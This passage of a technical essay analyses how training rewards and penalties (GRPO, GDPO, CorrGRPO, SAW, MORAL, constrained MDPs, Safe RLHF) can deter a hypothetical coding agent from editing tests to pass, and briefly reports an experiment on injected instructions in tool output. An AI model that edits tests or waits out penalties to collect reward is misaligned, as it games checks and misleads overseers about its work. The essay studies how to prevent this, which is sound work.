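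| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The agent keeps off the lawn only when α is 1.2 or lower. Lowering α slows forgiveness but doesn't affect the return of the compliant route, so the designer can lower it until that route is best. In a simulated road junction, an agent that recovered its reputation in 15 steps also tended to break the norms more often than one that needed 45.

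Because reputation multiplies the task reward, the penalty grows as the reward does. If the coding agent edits the tests and collects its reward in the same step, editing is worth 0 whether a pass is worth 10 or 1,000. Honest repair is worth 60% of the reward for a pass in either case.

However, the agent may be able to wait for forgiveness. With α at 10, it can edit the tests, take three harmless steps and submit on the fourth. If waiting carries no penalty, this is worth 10 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 6.56 at a discount factor of 0.9, more than the 6 for immediate repair. With α at 5, it must wait one more step, which reduces the value of editing to 5.9, less than repair. But at a discount factor of 0.99, editing is still worth 6.36 after a 45-step wait. The designer no longer has to choose a weight but must choose a forgiveness rate, which depends on how long the agent can wait before editing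 is worth less than repair.

Reputation also does little to deter a second violation right after the first. An agent whose reputation is already 0 loses only a little recovery time by editing another test. A fixed penalty per edit doesn't have this problem.

### How group comparisons change the sum

The calculations so far compare expected returns. Language models often learn from a different quantity, the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response scored than others in its comparison group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and adds up the rewards for each one. The advantage of response *j* is

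A<sub>*j*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*j*</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A response with an advantage of 0 has no effect.

A penalty applied equally to every response in the group therefore doesn't change the advantages. Subtracting 1,000 from each reward, for example, lowers the mean by 1,000 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If all the coding agent's samples edit the tests and pass, they all score 10 − *w* and have an advantage of 0, however large *w* is.

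This matters most when the agent already has a bad habit. If it edits the tests in 99% of its attempts, 92% of groups of 8 will contain only attempts that edit the tests, and in those groups the penalty has no effect. Even with groups of 64, this happens in 53% of them. The designer may need to give the agent some examples of honest repair first, so that groups contain better attempts to reinforce.

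Very heavy penalties cause a different problem in mixed groups. Suppose a group contains one successful repair, one failed repair and two edits. The table gives the advantages at three weights. (These and later calculations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.)

| Response | *w* = 5 | *w* = 11 | *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful honest repair | 1.22 | 1.49 | 0.87 |
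| Failed honest repair | −1.22 | −0.37 | 0.86 |
| Editing the tests (each) | 0 | −0.56 | −0.87 |

With a penalty of 5, a failed repair scores worse than an edit, so the agent learns only over many groups that repair is better on average. With a penalty of 11, the failed repair scores better than the edit within this group. With a penalty of 1,000, the failed repair gets almost the same advantage as the successful one because the penalty dominates the standard deviation. The agent then learns not to edit, but learns almost nothing about how to repair code.

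### Normalising each signal first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO discards information by adding each response's rewards together before comparing responses. Suppose two responses can each earn one point for success and one for compliance. Their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the second response earned both points in the latter case.

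Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the GRPO formula to each signal separately and then adds the results:

A<sub>*j*</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (normalised success of *j*) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (normalised compliance of *j*).

When one response earns both points and the other earns neither, the advantages are now −1.41 and 1.41. A final step subtracts the mean of the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so the updates don't grow as the designer adds signals.

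Normalising each signal before adding them stops a larger success reward from outweighing the act penalty. Raising the reward from 10 to 100, for example, leaves the normalised success signal unchanged. Another benefit is that violations count for more when they are rare. A single violation in a group of eight responses has a normalised compliance score of −2.47, compared with −0.94 for each violation when there are four. But GDPO can't recover a penalty that every response shares, because a signal with no variation contributes 0.

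Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of their results, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (1.5B): average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use (1.5B): correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME competition mathematics (1.5B): accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME: answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
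| CodeContests programming (7B): tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| CodeContests: programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The model scored 29.8% on AIME before this training, so the difference between the two methods reflects accuracy lost with GRPO rather than gained with GDPO. GDPO shortened the model's answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On two of the five mathematics benchmarks, however, the 7B model was slightly more accurate with GRPO. The rules in these experiments covered format and length, which a program can check exactly. The results are good evidence about balancing several rewards, but they don't test a norm that the model could get more reward by secretly breaking.

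Some GRPO variants subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Skipping the division also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. But in Liu and colleagues' test, the 1.5B model trained this way never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

### A tie that neither method breaks

Suppose that in a group of three responses from the coding agent, the first two edit the tests and pass, and the third attempts an honest repair and fails. If success and compliance each earn one point, the success scores are (1, 1, 0) and the compliance scores are (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three responses an advantage of 0.

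Liu and colleagues use these same numbers to argue for GDPO, which they say would produce non-zero advantages. With equal weights, it doesn't.

| Response | Normalised success | Normalised compliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, passes | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Edit, passes | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Honest repair, fails | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |

Each compliance score is 1 minus the success score, so the two signals have the same spread, and their deviations from the mean are opposite and cancel. This happens whenever two equally weighted signals add up to the same total for every response. GDPO improves on GRPO when the totals differ, and it can break some ties among three or more signals. But it fails here, because every success involved a violation and every honest attempt failed.

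Unequal weights break the tie. If compliance has a weight of 2 and success a weight of 1, both methods give the edits −0.58 and the honest attempt 1.15, before GDPO's final batch step. The methods differ when the weights are close. With a weight of 1.01 on compliance, each edit totals 1 and the honest attempt 1.01, and GRPO scales this difference up to the same advantages of −0.58 and 1.15. GDPO gives −0.006 and 0.012, which reflects how little the designer preferred compliance. Under GRPO, a small change in the weights can therefore reverse the whole update for such a group.

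### Paying for success only when the agent complied

The designer can also make one reward conditional on another. If success counts only when the agent obeyed the norm, the success scores in the group of three become (0, 0, 0). The compliance scores are still (0, 0, 1), so either method favours the honest attempt without any adjustment to the weights.

Like a reputation score, a conditional reward can handle rising stakes, because editing the tests earns nothing when the judge catches it, however large the prize. With a judge that catches 80% of edits and wrongly flags 10% of honest repairs, editing is worth 20% of the prize on average and honest repair 54%. Which action is worth more doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but it still depends on the difficulty of the task. If honest repair succeeds only one time in ten, it is worth 9%, and the agent edits the tests unless the judge catches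 more than 91% of edits.

If editing only forfeits the reward, an agent that can't repair the code has no reason to stop and report the failure instead, because both options earn 0. A small separate penalty for editing is enough to break the tie. It doesn't have to outweigh the reward, because the reward is already withheld.

Liu and colleagues tested conditional rewards because changing the weights often had little effect. They wanted a mathematics model to prioritize correct answers over short ones, but short answers were much easier to learn. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. When they rewarded short answers only if they were also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this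 conditional reward, adjusting the weights had more predictable effects.

They advise making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. A designer of act signals shouldn't copy this directly, because the condition should protect whichever signal has priority. For the coding agent, compliance has priority, but it is also the easier reward, since the agent can comply just by stopping. If compliance counted only after a success, the compliance scores in the group of three would be (0, 0, 0) and the totals (1, 1, 0), so training would reinforce editing.

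A conditional reward also suits norms that permit a range of behaviour. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and counted the score for good language only if the description's length was within a set range of a reference description's length, so the model could use any length in that range. They chose this over a penalty that grows with the difference in length because such a penalty could push the model towards the reference length before it had explored alternatives.

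### What later work disputes

Two later papers differ on how training should weigh the signals. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's total reward, including the designer's relative weights, and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends mostly on whichever signal has the widest numerical range. *CorrGRPO* instead divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between all pairs of signals, including each signal with itself. When two signals largely repeat each other, this number rises and the update shrinks.

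In programming tests, CorrGRPO had a higher average pass rate than GDPO on all four model sizes, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Adding CorrGRPO's correction to GDPO didn't improve the average, which fell slightly from 48.9% to 48.2%.

Hu and colleagues' security experiment is closer to the coding agent's problem. A model earned one point for completing a user's task and another for not following malicious instructions hidden in tool output. Without attacks, a 3B model completed 20 of 21 tasks after CorrGRPO training, compared with 11 after GRPO training. But 6 of 390 attacks on it succeeded after CorrGRPO, compared with none after GRPO. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 5 for one of the other two models and fell from 8 to 6 for the other. On a separate benchmark, CorrGRPO lowered the attack success rate for all three models, in one case from 13.5% to 6.2%. CorrGRPO therefore seems to make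 agents more useful without consistently making them less secure, though the experiment didn't include GDPO.

CorrGRPO doesn't break the tie in the group of three, because within any group it only rescales GRPO's advantages. If the designer breaks the tie with unequal weights, CorrGRPO may also make the advantages far too large. When success and compliance are exact opposites, the correlations add up to 0. The published code adds one millionth before taking the square root, so it divides by 0.001. With weights of 1 and 2, the advantages would be about −333 for each edit and 667 for the honest attempt, large enough to outweigh the rest of the batch. A designer with conflicting signals should cap these values.

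He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, object to fixed weights under both GRPO and GDPO. A model learns some rewards sooner than others, and once it has learned one, the remaining differences between responses' scores for that reward are mostly noise. GDPO magnifies that noise because it gives every signal the same spread. Suppose a judge gives three innocent responses compliance scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, and only the second response succeeds. With equal weights, GDPO gives the first two the same advantage of 0.58, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 in the judge's scores counts as much as completing the task. GRPO would clearly favour the second response.

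SAW recalculates the weights for every batch. It divides each signal's standard deviation by its mean and gives more weight to signals with a higher ratio. On a tool-use benchmark, this improved overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points and added less than 3% to training time. In the same tests, plain GDPO scored 35.6% on the 3B model and plain GRPO scored 36.3%, so GDPO's advantage is less general than Liu et al. suggest. He et al. tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

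Reducing the weight on a signal once the model has learned it makes sense for formatting but is dangerous for a norm. As violations become rare, the compliance scores become nearly uniform, and SAW lowers their weight. Suppose the coding agent earns one point for success and one for compliance, and attempts an honest repair whenever it doesn't edit the tests. If it edits the tests in 1% of its attempts, SAW gives compliance only 11% of the weight. An edit then earns 0.89 on average and an honest attempt 0.64, so the agent has a reason to edit more often. In this example, the weight on compliance is too low to deter editing whenever the agent edits in less than about 8% of its attempts.

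He and colleagues let the designer multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities. A priority of 10 for compliance would reduce that 8% to about 0.1%. It would be simpler to leave the act signal out of the reweighting, or to use an algorithm that raises the penalty when violations exceed a limit.

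## Choosing a trade-off when no weights are agreed

With fixed weights, the designer must decide before training how much success makes up for one violation. People may disagree about that number, or not know what behaviour it would produce. *Multi-objective* reinforcement learning, which Vamplew and colleagues defend, postpones the decision by keeping the reward as a vector. The designer computes a set of policies that trade off outcomes and violations differently, and people compare how the policies behave before choosing one.

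*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) argues that choosing between actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical ones. Transport planners, for example, may be unable to put a number on a beautiful view that a new train line would spoil, especially if they are a committee whose members want different things. They can still compare several finished plans and say which they prefer.

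*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues that setting the weights first also gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else. Engineers usually adjust a reward until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable, but a much better policy may exist at weights they never tried. The paper cites two studies of a controller for a mechanical clutch. The first got acceptable results with a single reward, and the second found better policies by trying several ways of combining the objectives. The effect of changing the weights is also hard to predict. For the coding agent, doubling the penalty per edit from 1.5 to 3 changes nothing, while doubling it from 3 to 6 stops all test-editing.

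### The Pareto front and what weights can reach

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The convex hull from the earlier weight calculation contains only the policies that maximize some weighted sum of the objectives.

These sets can differ. Suppose the coding agent can also run an automatic repair tool, which makes the suite pass with probability 0.7 but accidentally overwrites a test file half the time. Each overwrite counts as one violation.

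| Policy | Expected outcome | Expected violations | On the Pareto front? | Penalties at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair (R) | 6 | 0 | Yes | Above 4 |
| Repair tool (T) | 7 | 0.5 | Yes | None |
| Editing the tests (E) | 10 | 1 | Yes | Below 4 |
| Stopping and reporting (S) | 0 | 0 | No | None |

In the plot below, better policies are higher up and further to the left.

```
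Expected outcome
 10 |                     E
  9 |                .
  8 |           .
  7 |      .    T
  6 | R
    |
  0 | S
    +----------------------
      0        0.5        1
       Expected violations
```

Honest repair dominates stopping because it has a better outcome and no more violations than stopping. No option in the table dominates the tool. But with a penalty of *w* per violation, the tool scores 7 − 0.5*w*, which is more than honest repair only if *w* is below 2 and more than editing only if *w* is above 6. These conditions can't both hold, so the tool never scores highest under any weighting of the two signals.

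The dots are policies that choose at random between honest repair and editing. A policy that edits in half of its runs has an outcome of 8 and 0.5 violations on average, so it dominates the tool. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same if policies can be random, and here both become the line from R to E. A weight still can't pick out a particular point between the ends, because at a penalty of 4 every policy on the line scores 6.

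The tool is therefore worth considering only if the designer rules out random policies. Doing so can be reasonable, because half of the random policy's runs are deliberate cheating and two users with the same problem would get different treatment. Hayes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a commuter who wants a good balance of cost and comfort on average and one who wants it on every journey.

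The designer can approximate the convex hull by training a policy at each of many weights and keeping the distinct policies. This takes a lot of compute for a large model. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) instead trains one policy that takes the preferences as an input.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, avoid computing the whole set by asking a person questions while a single policy trains. Their method has four steps:

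1. Infer a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. A policy learns to imitate the expert while a classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the reward comes from the classifier. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the task.
2. Start with a wide range of equally likely weights, and train the agent on their average.
3. Show a person two of the agent's runs and ask which is better. The method picks a pair that should rule out many weights whichever answer the person gives.
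4. Update the probabilities of the weights, continue training on the new average, and return to step 3.

The update assumes that a person with weights **w** prefers run *i* to run *j* with probability

exp(**w** · **r**<sub>*i*</sub>) / [exp(**w** · **r**<sub>*i*</sub>) + exp(**w** · **r**<sub>*j*</sub>)],

where **r** is the vector of total rewards for a run. Suppose the right penalty for editing a test is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and a person prefers an honest failure to a pass obtained by editing. This answer has a probability of 0.7% if the penalty is 5 and 99.3% if it is 15, so it raises the probability of 15 from 50% to 99.3%. If every reward and penalty were a tenth as large, the same answer would raise it only to 62%. Large rewards thus let one careless answer rule out the right weights. To limit this, Peschl and colleagues divide each inferred reward by the return that the imitating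 policy earns.

The method was tested in a small simulated emergency. The agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and earned a task reward for each step it spent at a fire extinguisher. It inferred a reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. When it asked questions, the preferred run was always the one with more people rescued, with ties broken by time at the extinguisher. The comparison method learned one reward from answers alone.

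| Method | Questions | People rescued | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward learned from answers | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL needed far fewer questions than the other method, but only MORAL had the demonstrations and the task reward. The more useful result is that a weighted sum produced good behaviour for someone who gave strict priority to rescues.

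In a second test, the agent delivered packages in a larger grid. One expert demonstrated helping people and another cleaning, and both avoided breaking vases. With 25 questions per run, the agent learned policies that mostly matched whatever ratio of delivering, helping and cleaning the answers favoured. Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as it trained, because the rewards inferred from both experts discouraged breaking them and the method doesn't allow negative weights.

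This protection works only if every reward includes the norm. The delivery reward did not count broken vases, and agents that gave that reward more weight broke more vases. The coding agent's outcome signal likewise does not count test-editing, so answers that favour passing the tests by any means could reduce the weight on violations almost to zero.

A program supplied all the answers in these experiments, and real people would be less consistent. When 10% of the answers were random, the policies matched the desired ratios much less closely. The method also relies on one person to choose the trade-off, so it doesn't resolve disagreements about it.

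### Switching between two policies

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018; the 2019 published version is titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues combine two trained policies instead of two rewards. They tested this on Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. The game gives 10 points for each dot, 500 for winning and 200 for each ghost eaten, and takes away 500 for losing and 1 for each step.

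One policy learned to maximise points and scored 1,675.86 on average. The other learned from 100 demonstration games in which the player tried not to eat ghosts. The player was a program that received a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost it ate and made 3% of its moves at random to imitate human error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* inferred a reward function from the player's behaviour in these games, and the second policy trained on that function. This policy scored 1,268.52 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

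A third program, the *orchestrator*, picks which policy makes each move. Its only input is the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man can eat. It learns from a weighted sum of two values, with weight λ on the inferred reward and 1 − λ on points. Each value includes the expected future return.

Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values, the orchestrator used the points policy until Pac-Man could eat ghosts, then switched to the constrained policy until the ghosts became dangerous again. A record of these switches shows which policy was in control when something went wrong.

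But the designer still sets λ by hand as a fixed weight, and the behaviour changes as abruptly as the coding agent's does at a penalty of 4. Switching could also gain little, because a player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, about 100 points more than the constrained policy scored.

The orchestrator also estimates each policy's future return as if that policy will stay in control, which may be wrong. A coding agent's outcome policy might spend several steps gaining access to the test files, and then the honest policy might take over before any edit is made. The agent would have wasted those steps, and gaining access might itself break a norm.

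The constrained policy's reward also includes success at the game, which is the mixture that Knoks and Slavkovik object to. The inferred weights, multiplied by 1,000, are 2.84 for a dot, 55.07 for winning, −970.59 for eating a ghost and −234.34 for losing. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth about 289, and eating all 97 dots raises the total to about 565. This is less than the penalty for eating a ghost, so eating one for certain is never worthwhile, if we ignore discounting. But a chance of up to about 30% of eating a ghost would be worth taking to win instead of lose. The objection therefore matters in practice, although only slightly in this game.

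The mixture is hard to avoid when rewards come from demonstrations, because the demonstrators were also trying to win. It is better to judge the agent's conduct by a separate count of the ghosts it eats, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, than to delete every reward term except the one for ghosts. With only that term, the constrained policy would have no reason to eat dots or avoid losing. MORAL needs the same safeguard, because its inferred rewards also mix several kinds of behaviour. In the delivery test, each expert's reward covered vases and one other task, either helping or cleaning, so a single weight controlled both.

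### Ethical theories as voters

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) starts from uncertainty about which ethical theory is right. Each theory has its own reward function and a *credence*, the probability the designer assigns to the theory being correct. Suppose the designer gives 60% to a theory that counts outcomes and 40% to one that counts violations. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results. With a penalty of 1 per violation, editing the tests scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 and honest repair scores 3.6. With a penalty of 1,000, honest repair scores far higher than editing the tests. But the best policy under the second theory is the same at either penalty, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

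*Nash voting* doesn't need a common scale. Each theory has a separate learning program with an equal budget of votes for each episode. At every step, the program can cast votes for or against any action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence of its theory, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to maximise its own theory's return, given how the other programs vote. Multiplying a theory's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change its preferences or its budget, so the theory gains no influence.

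Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent intervenes. In the simplest version, the agent can divert the trolley so that it hits one person instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the agent's action however large *X* was, because both programs used their whole budget on their preferred action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, the programs saved votes if the first was less serious, so the stakes affected the agent's choices.

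Another version added a compromise.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Diverting the trolley ranks second under both theories when *X* is above 2, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor training artefacts. The agent sometimes chose it when the programs had trained without information about which theory they were voting against.

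*Variance voting* avoids this problem by counting how strongly each theory favors each action. It divides each theory's scores by their typical spread, then adds them up, weighted by credence. When the credences were similar, the agent chose the compromise, and its choices also depended on the number of people at risk. But adding an option that no theory favors can change the result. For example, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one.

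Suppose the trolley always threatens ten people and the utilitarian theory has a credence of 60%. With only the two original actions, the agent diverts the trolley. Adding the doomsday action greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between one death and ten shrinks from 2 to 0.065 after division. The deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only from 2 to 0.22. The agent now does nothing, although both theories rank doomsday last. Nash voting didn't have this problem in the experiment.

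Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that, unless one voter decides everything, a voting system without randomness cannot meet both of these reasonable conditions: it never chooses an option if every voter prefers another, and adding an option never makes it switch between two existing ones. Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance voting meets the first condition, and they suspect that Nash voting meets only the second.

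Nash voting ignores the stakes, which can be an advantage for an act signal. If the coding agent can only repair the code honestly or edit the tests, and the rule-based theory has the higher credence, the agent leaves the tests alone whether a pass is worth 10 or 1,000. But if the outcome theory has a credence of 51%, the agent always edits them. The designer doesn't need a common scale but does need credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman suggest could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey. They also describe how to train the agent under many credences, so that the designer can change them later without retraining.

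### What the front leaves undecided

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that without a common scale, choosing a policy from the Pareto front is "fundamentally underdetermined". This seems right. In the coding example, the front still contains both honest repair and editing the tests, and the designer needed help choosing between them.

Fixed weights, though, only settle this question earlier, when people know less about the results. Computing the front removes dominated policies without requiring agreement on weights. Each choice from the front also narrows the range of penalties that a person could consistently hold, which helps with the earlier test of whether one number is enough. Someone who chooses honest repair when a pass is worth 10 must put the penalty at 4 or more. If they would accept editing when a pass is worth 1,000, they must put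 it at 400 or less. People who disagree still need a vote or someone with the authority to decide.

Ghasemi and Crowley would prefer to train virtues, meaning dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives change. They think that rules written in advance fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs. Their recommended techniques include learning from imperfect role models and penalising an agent for departing from a model policy that behaves virtuously. With this penalty, the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ*L*, where *L* is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and the model policy's.

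This doesn't avoid choosing a trade-off either. Suppose the model policy always attempts an honest repair, while the coding agent edits the tests with probability *p* and otherwise attempts an honest repair. The agent maximises 6 + 4*p* − λ*p*², so for any λ above 2 its best choice is *p* = 2/λ. With λ at 20 it edits the tests in 10% of runs, and no finite λ stops it completely. Ghasemi and Crowley present a research agenda rather than experiments, and acknowledge that choosing λ can be difficult. They also leave open whether any of their methods can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single number.

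Their suggestion of a minimum standard for each virtue is more helpful here. None of the three ways of choosing would select the repair tool in the earlier example. MORAL and variance voting use weighted sums, Nash voting can't choose an action that no theory ranks first, and an orchestrator can use the tool only if one of its two policies does. But if people agree to allow at most 0.5 expected violations and rule out random policies, using the tool has the best outcome of the remaining policies. They can agree on that limit without agreeing on how many points a violation is worth.

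## Limiting violations with a budget

To enforce a limit on violations, training has to find the policy with the best expected outcome among those whose expected violations stay within a *budget*, *d*. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It gives an MDP one or more extra signals, each with its own limit. With one norm, the problem is

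maximise J<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ *d*,

where J<sub>R</sub>(π) is the expected return from the outcome signal under policy π, and J<sub>C</sub>(π) is the expected total of violations.

### One edit in ten

Suppose the coding agent has a budget of 0.1 expected violations per task. If it edits the tests with probability *p* and otherwise attempts an honest repair, its expected outcome is 6 + 4*p* and its expected violations are *p*. The best policy within the budget therefore edits the tests one time in ten and scores 6.4. An agent that must do the same thing every time can score only 6 within the budget, by always attempting the repair.

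Raising the budget to 0.11 would add 0.04 to the outcome, which is 4 points per additional violation. This rate is the *multiplier*, λ. It equals the weight at which editing and honest repair score equally, but the designer doesn't have to work it out beforehand. If a pass is worth 100 instead of 10, a fixed penalty of 5 no longer prevents any edits. With the budget, the agent still edits only one time in ten, and the multiplier rises to 40.

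The designer has to choose the threshold of 0.1. Makarova and Abbas, whose logical constraints can also include probabilities, admit that such thresholds may look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable in a given use. That approach suits accidents, such as a repair tool overwriting a file, but it is less clear how anyone would derive an acceptable rate of cheating.

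How strict the budget is also depends on which tasks the average covers. If half of the agent's tasks have no failing tests, an average of 0.1 edits per task lets it edit one time in five when tests do fail. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example in which the best policy changes with how often the agent starts in each state, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. The simplest remedy is to average only over tasks in which the agent could break the norm.

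### How the multiplier finds its level

Most algorithms search for the multiplier during training. The agent trains on the outcome minus λ times the violations, and after each task or batch the algorithm applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violations − *d*)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that η is 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent always takes the option that currently scores higher, choosing repair in a tie.

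| Tasks | What the agent does | Multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Edits every time | 4.5 |
| 6 to 11 | Attempts repair every time | 3.9 |
| 12 | Edits | 4.8 |
| 13 to 21 | Attempts repair every time | 3.9 |

The last two rows then repeat. An edit raises the multiplier by 0.9 and a repair lowers it by 0.1, so the multiplier can stay near 4 only if the agent edits in one task out of ten. In the first 1,000 tasks the agent makes 104 edits, four more than one in ten. The extra edits come from the first five tasks, when the multiplier is too low, and a designer can avoid them by starting the multiplier at 10.

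But at any moment this agent's policy is either to edit every time or to repair every time, and it averages one edit in ten tasks only because it switches between the two. If the designer stops training after task 11 and releases the agent, it will edit the tests on every task.

Szepesvári traces the problem to the relative speed of the two updates. Nearly all the published algorithms that use two speeds update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, which makes the policy swing between extremes. He recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy. In his simulation, an agent with two actions had to take the less rewarding one at least half of the time. Only the recommended arrangement settled on the right mixture, and it did so slowly and with worrying oscillations. He had not seen a complete proof that it works. Averaging over training, or adding a small extra penalty for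 violations, can also reduce the swings.

### Why a fixed reward cannot hold the mixture

Even when the designer knows that the right multiplier is 4, training on a fixed penalty of 4 is not enough. At that penalty every mixture of editing and honest repair scores 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer editing one time in ten to editing every time. At 3.99 it always edits, and at 4.01 it never does.

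Szepesvári generalises the argument. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best policy in the constrained problem, maximising a weighted sum can't be enough to find that best policy. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well, but only an even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the coding agent stays at one edit in ten because the multiplier will rise if it edits more often.

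He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes such constraints. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action, and doesn't change over time, can't express a broader class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

Both results assume that the definition of the state stays the same. If the state also recorded the agent's last nine tasks, an ordinary reward could heavily penalise any edit made when those nine tasks already included one. The agent would then edit at most once in any ten consecutive tasks, without randomising. This is the same remedy as for the norm about reporting exactly once, and it has the same drawback that the designer has to know in advance what to record.

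Szepesvári points out that randomising what each customer gets also makes the result hard for the designer to explain or account for. However, an optimal policy exists that randomises in no more states than there are limits. The designer can rule out randomness altogether, but then even checking whether any policy meets the limits can become computationally intractable.

### The main algorithms

*Lagrangian* methods alternate between training the policy and updating the multiplier, as in the example. For tasks with many steps, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training two *critics*, models that predict future totals from each state, one for reward and the other for violations. Suppose the second critic predicts 0.1 further violations from the coding agent's current state, and 0.4 after the agent asks for write access to the test folder. The request raises the predicted violations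 by 0.3, so training can discourage it before a violation happens.

*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep the policy within its limits throughout learning as well as at the end. This matters for an agent that learns on real systems. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the simpler Lagrangian methods met their limits more consistently than constrained policy optimisation in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

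In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied *PID control*, a standard engineering technique, to the multiplier. The ordinary update only adds up past excesses, so the multiplier keeps rising until violations have fallen below the budget. PID control also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, which reduces the swings. PID control still can't produce the one-in-ten mixture for an agent that switches completely at a multiplier of 4, but trained policies usually change more gradually.

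### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons of its responses by people, who usually judge only which response is better overall. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers compared helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and labeled each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

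Dai and colleagues then used these answers to train a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, with unsafe responses scoring above 0 and safe ones below. They aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced the limit with a multiplier.

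The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses to the training data. On the team's own test set, harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human ratings on a chess-style Elo scale, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

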